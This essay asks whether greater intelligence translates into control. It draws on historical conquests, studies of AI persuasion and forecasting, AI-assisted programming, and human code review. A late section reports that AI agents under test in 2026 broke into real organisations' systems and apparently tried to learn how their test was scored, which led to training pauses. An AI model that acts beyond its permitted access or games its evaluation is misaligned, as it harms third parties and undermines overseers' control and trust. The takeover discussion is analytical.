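Albuquerque's campaign is his best answer, because it involved neither plague nor civil war, and some opponents had more cannons than the Portuguese did. But Albuquerque had better ships and more support from home than the other two, and he needed only to hold certain ports, not to rule the countries behind them. His success shows how much a small force can gain by controlling the right places, which is a more limited result than conquering an empire.

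Steel, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas and clearly helped the Spaniards, but the advantage they gave is easy to exaggerate. The guns took about two minutes to reload, so the Spaniards fought mostly with swords, and many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the other factor was skill at strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. Pizarro, for instance, could copy Cortés's method of seizing the ruler.

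Restall rejects the idea that the Spaniards won by superior cunning. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports his view that the Aztecs were skilled diplomats who understood power politics well, and that disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel defeated them. Kokotajlo makes a more modest claim than the one Restall rejects, that the Spaniards' advantage was experience with unfamiliar peoples, not greater intelligence. But his main evidence is an imagined army of 500, and nobody can check how it would have done.

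Even if Kokotajlo is right, the conquests provide little direct evidence about intelligence, because there is no reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they fought. They show that a small group with the right advantages can take control. To apply this to AI, Kokotajlo has to assume that greater intelligence could substitute for experience. That's plausible for problems a machine can reason through or practise on, but much less certain for judging which broken promises a foreign ally will tolerate. Unlike the Inca emperor, people would also have the advantage of knowing about Cortés.

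### The expeditions that failed

All three conquests are famous because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often such attempts work. Kokotajlo denies that he picked unusual cases. He predicted that there would be a third example from the same period and then found Albuquerque, and the Aztec and Inca empires, the two largest in the Americas, both fell. This makes pure luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't establish how often small forces succeed.

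When asked about failures after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. If Cortés and Pizarro were the only successes, the success rate was roughly 14% to 25%. That range is based on a guess, and most of the failed expeditions never met an empire they could try to conquer. Even the successful campaigns came close to disaster. Cortés lost many of his men escaping from Tenochtitlan, and Manco Inca, a ruler the Spaniards had installed in Peru, wiped out four columns of their reinforcements when he rebelled.

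Pánfilo de Narváez led a larger Spanish force to arrest Cortés in 1520 and lost to him. Eight years later he landed in Florida with several hundred men to conquer it. He had the same kinds of weapons as Cortés and long experience of the Americas, but he found no rich empire to capture and no powerful neighbours who wanted his help against it. About 300 of his men marched inland, and four of them reached Mexico alive in 1536.

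## Whether AI skill has turned into influence and results

Researchers can compare today's AI systems with skilled people at a task, then check whether doing better at it leads to lasting results. That makes these systems easier to study than Cortés, whose skill at winning allies nobody can now test. Persuasion is the natural place to start, since a machine without an army would also need allies.

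### Fourteen minutes of argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages for about fourteen minutes with a persuader who argued for it, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a person or a language model, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, so the researchers could subtract any change not caused by the arguments.

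Beating random members of the public wouldn't prove much, so the researchers also recruited much better opponents. One group of 87 came from the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The third group was professional canvassers from a fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

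| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of people.

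The AI's advantage seems to have come from the sheer quantity of its writing. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write replies as short and slow as the debaters' own, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared completely. The number of factual claims in its average conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. (The claims didn't have to be true. False ones went with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were bad at telling them apart.)

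In Bostrom's terms, the AI was superior in speed but not obviously in quality. Speed is still an advantage, and more computing power can increase it. But it may not carry over to face-to-face conversation, where nobody can get through 294 words in a second.

### A pound for charity

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. The first three experiments don't test it, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy in a survey.

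The fourth comes slightly closer to testing the prediction. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' company had raised £824,297 in earlier years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Donating left participants poorer, but by a pound at most, and many people are glad to have given to a children's charity. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the stakes as low. Their study therefore leaves the prediction untested. A real test would have to risk something participants badly wanted to keep, such as their savings, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it.

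The results do count against the broader idea that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion, because they show that this is false in written conversation. Scott Alexander doubts that evolution happened to leave people near the limit of forecasting, and his doubt seems sound for persuasion too.

Most of the effect didn't last, though. In September 2026 the researchers collected new ratings from 2,782 people in the first three experiments, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to tell from zero. The researchers also gave participants in the fourth experiment another pound, about four and a half months after the first, and detected no effect of the earlier conversation on how much they donated.

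A shift that shrinks by six-sevenths in ten months falls far short of lasting control. But a short-lived change of mind is enough for some decisions, such as how to vote on election day, and a chatbot that talks to somebody every week could renew its arguments as their effect fades. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. These conversations would also be harder to arrange than the ones in the study, since the participants were paid volunteers and most voters won't sit through fourteen minutes of political argument unpaid.

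The researchers also chose what the models argued for, so any influence belonged to the people who wrote the instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues add that giving both sides of a dispute the same AI might not make the contest fair, because the company that built it could decide which positions it will argue for.

### The Metaculus Cup

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a website where people forecast everything from oil prices to disease outbreaks. Hundreds of entrants forecast events over about four months, and AI systems finished first, second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, one man in Texas built the winning system in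 less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the systems of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author has worked with one of the start-ups, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Metaculus runs a stricter test, a series of tournaments that compare AI systems with ten professional forecasters it calls Pros. It combines the forecasts of the ten AI systems that did best on a separate set of questions, then scores the result against the Pros' combined forecasts on questions both teams answered. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

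| Tournament | AI team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros are still ahead of the AI systems, Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, but by so little that it could easily be luck. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Metaculus also found that the Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but that when the AI team did better, it often won by a larger margin.

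### Superforecasters from 2024

A second comparison, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, the people with the best forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The Institute doesn't claim that AI has surpassed superforecasters, and it warns that its human forecasts date from 2024.

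The AI systems and the superforecasters therefore answered different questions, and the Institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that AI developers now know what kinds of questions to prepare for, while the superforecasters didn't know what to expect and had to answer many questions quickly. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. The Institute plans a new round with human forecasters, which should resolve some of these issues.

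On the market questions, the AI systems could see the market's current price, which is itself a good forecast. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum contributor, found that 442 of ForecastBench's entrants did worse than they would have by copying that price. No entrant did reliably better than the price once Dominus allowed for the number of entrants. If 500 forecasters were all as good as the price, about 25 would by luck pass an ordinary 5% test of being better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

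This is roughly what you would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the best forecasters are already near the irreducible error. You would also expect it if people, machines and markets were all relying on the same news, in which case somebody with better information could still do better. AI systems have begun to look for such information. Telling the Future describes one that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters to find out where the Pope was going.

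The Metaculus scores don't yet show which of these explanations is right either. An AI team whose score rises from −20 to about zero in a year could be levelling off at the limit or on course to overtake the Pros. Good human forecasters also now use AI for much of their research, so the Pros may be more like chess centaurs (human-computer teams) than unaided people.

### From forecasts to plans and money

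Somebody who wants to control events needs to know not only what will probably happen, but also what will happen if they do one thing instead of another. This second kind of prediction involves *conditional* questions, such as how a party's election win would change the chance of a stock market crash, rather than ordinary ones, such as whether the party will win. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers consulted for the article thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, though they had no recent measurement.

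The Metaculus Cup also covers only a few months. A forecaster at Mantic, one of the start-ups, thinks human judgement is still better over periods of years. Good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to check this, so Barak and Edelman's claim that greater intelligence helps little with long-range strategy hasn't been fairly tested.

Forecasting skill has already made some people rich. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of the start-up Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. According to Hindustan Times, this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so we can infer little from it about what an ordinary user of AI could expect. FutureSearch, another start-up, began with $100,000 and had gained 6% since June. Summer's result would be hard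 to repeat with a large fund, which needs many more people to take the other side of its bets than a gambler with $35 does.

The start-ups also have customers, including hedge funds, which buy quickly because they can profit from a good forecast. Mantic has worked for the British government. A system that advises traders and officials has some influence over what they do, but so far they still make the decisions, and the money they pay goes to the system's owners.

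### From lines of code to finished programs

Programming offers the best evidence on whether AI skill leads to economic results, because programmers leave a detailed record at every stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that finish a line of code to agents that work on a task alone.

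| What they counted | Output with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose 2.8-fold, an increase of 180%, but releases, the versions that users get, rose by only 30%. Even that may overstate the benefit to users. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. New apps appeared faster overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

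The simplest explanation is a bottleneck. Suppose a job takes ten hours, five of them spent writing code and five on deciding what to build, checking the code and getting it approved. AI makes the writing ten times faster, so it takes half an hour. The whole job now takes

0.5 + 5 = 5.5 hours

which makes it 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 times faster. If the AI wrote the code instantly, the job would still take five hours and be only twice as fast. To make the whole job ten times faster, AI would have to take over at least nine of the ten hours.

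Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible version of this idea, in which extra code can partly replace human effort. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one can replace the other. It is zero if they have to go together in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels, and very large if they are interchangeable. The study's estimate is 0.25, which is low. If code and human effort count equally at some stage, the standard formula with that elasticity is

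output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

Both start at 1, so output does too. With 2.8 times the code and the same human effort, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited code it would rise to only 1.26, because nearly all the remaining delay is human. (The equal weights are only for illustration.)

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about external limits. Software is the field where AI is most advanced, so gains in other fields are probably smaller for now. But the calculation holds the human stages fixed, and a company can change them.

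### A company that ran short of reviewers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the target. A more cautious estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46.

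The engineers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request nearly doubled in size. They had unusually good conditions, including no spending limit on AI tools, so other companies will probably gain less.

At this company, as at most, another engineer normally reads a change before it goes into the product. The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to get through. The company dealt with this largely by relying less on people:

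- The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.
- The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, so quality probably didn't fall sharply. But he and his colleagues point out that this measure would miss faults that take longer to show.

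Barak and Edelman argued that people could keep up with AI because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. That may well be true of each pull request. But when AI produced answers much faster, checking became the slow part of the work, and the company let people do less of it. This happened because human review was keeping the managers from a target they had set, not because the AI took anything from anyone.

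Requiring human approval protects people only as long as they accept the delay, and competition gives them a reason not to. In *AI #197*, a newsletter from late 2026, thezvi reports that many people now expect very strong pressure to hand decisions over to AI once somebody builds a superintelligence. One software company's change to its review process is a very small example, and its managers could reverse it whenever they liked, but it resembles the route to control through AI advisers that Kokotajlo imagined.

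### Break-ins and pauses

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into the computer systems of real organisations. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

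The pauses show that the companies still controlled the computers their models ran on. The agents had temporarily gained access to other people's systems, which is far short of dominance. Eric Schmidt had suggested that people would notice a dangerous machine and turn it off, and in this case they did.

OpenAI was slow to notice its largest incident, however, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Its report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July and says it discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. A company can pause its own training at any time, but that doesn't undo what an agent has already done, and wouldn't stop a copy running on somebody else's computer.

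METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. It would be a mistake to treat the incidents as attempted takeovers that people defeated, and we can't infer from them how well a pause would work against a system that expected one and had prepared for it.

The pauses also did not show how long a company would be willing to stop. OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in use by the time of thezvi's newsletter. A delay of a few weeks sets an AI company back much less than a year's delay would, particularly if its rivals keep going.

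### How the predictions are doing

The sceptics' most successful prediction so far is their general one, that limits outside the AI would restrict what its skill could achieve. For example, a seventeenfold increase in lines of code produced only 30% more releases. Their prediction about forecasting still holds, but only by a quarter of a point per question, and one or two more tournaments could overturn it. Their prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests looks safer only because nobody has tested it.

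Bostrom expected machines to acquire the social skills that people thought computers would always lack, and he was right about written argument with strangers. This doesn't show that such skills lead to control, and in these studies the benefits went to whoever was using the AI.

The absence of a takeover is weak evidence for either side, because neither expected today's systems to take over. These systems lead the best human persuaders by four or five points on a hundred-point scale and are about level with the best forecasters. A clear AI lead on conditional forecasts, or on forecasts over periods of years, would be much better evidence that skill can lead to control. If AI systems kept improving at ordinary forecasts but still couldn't beat experienced people at conditional or long-range ones, Barak and Edelman's view would look considerably stronger.
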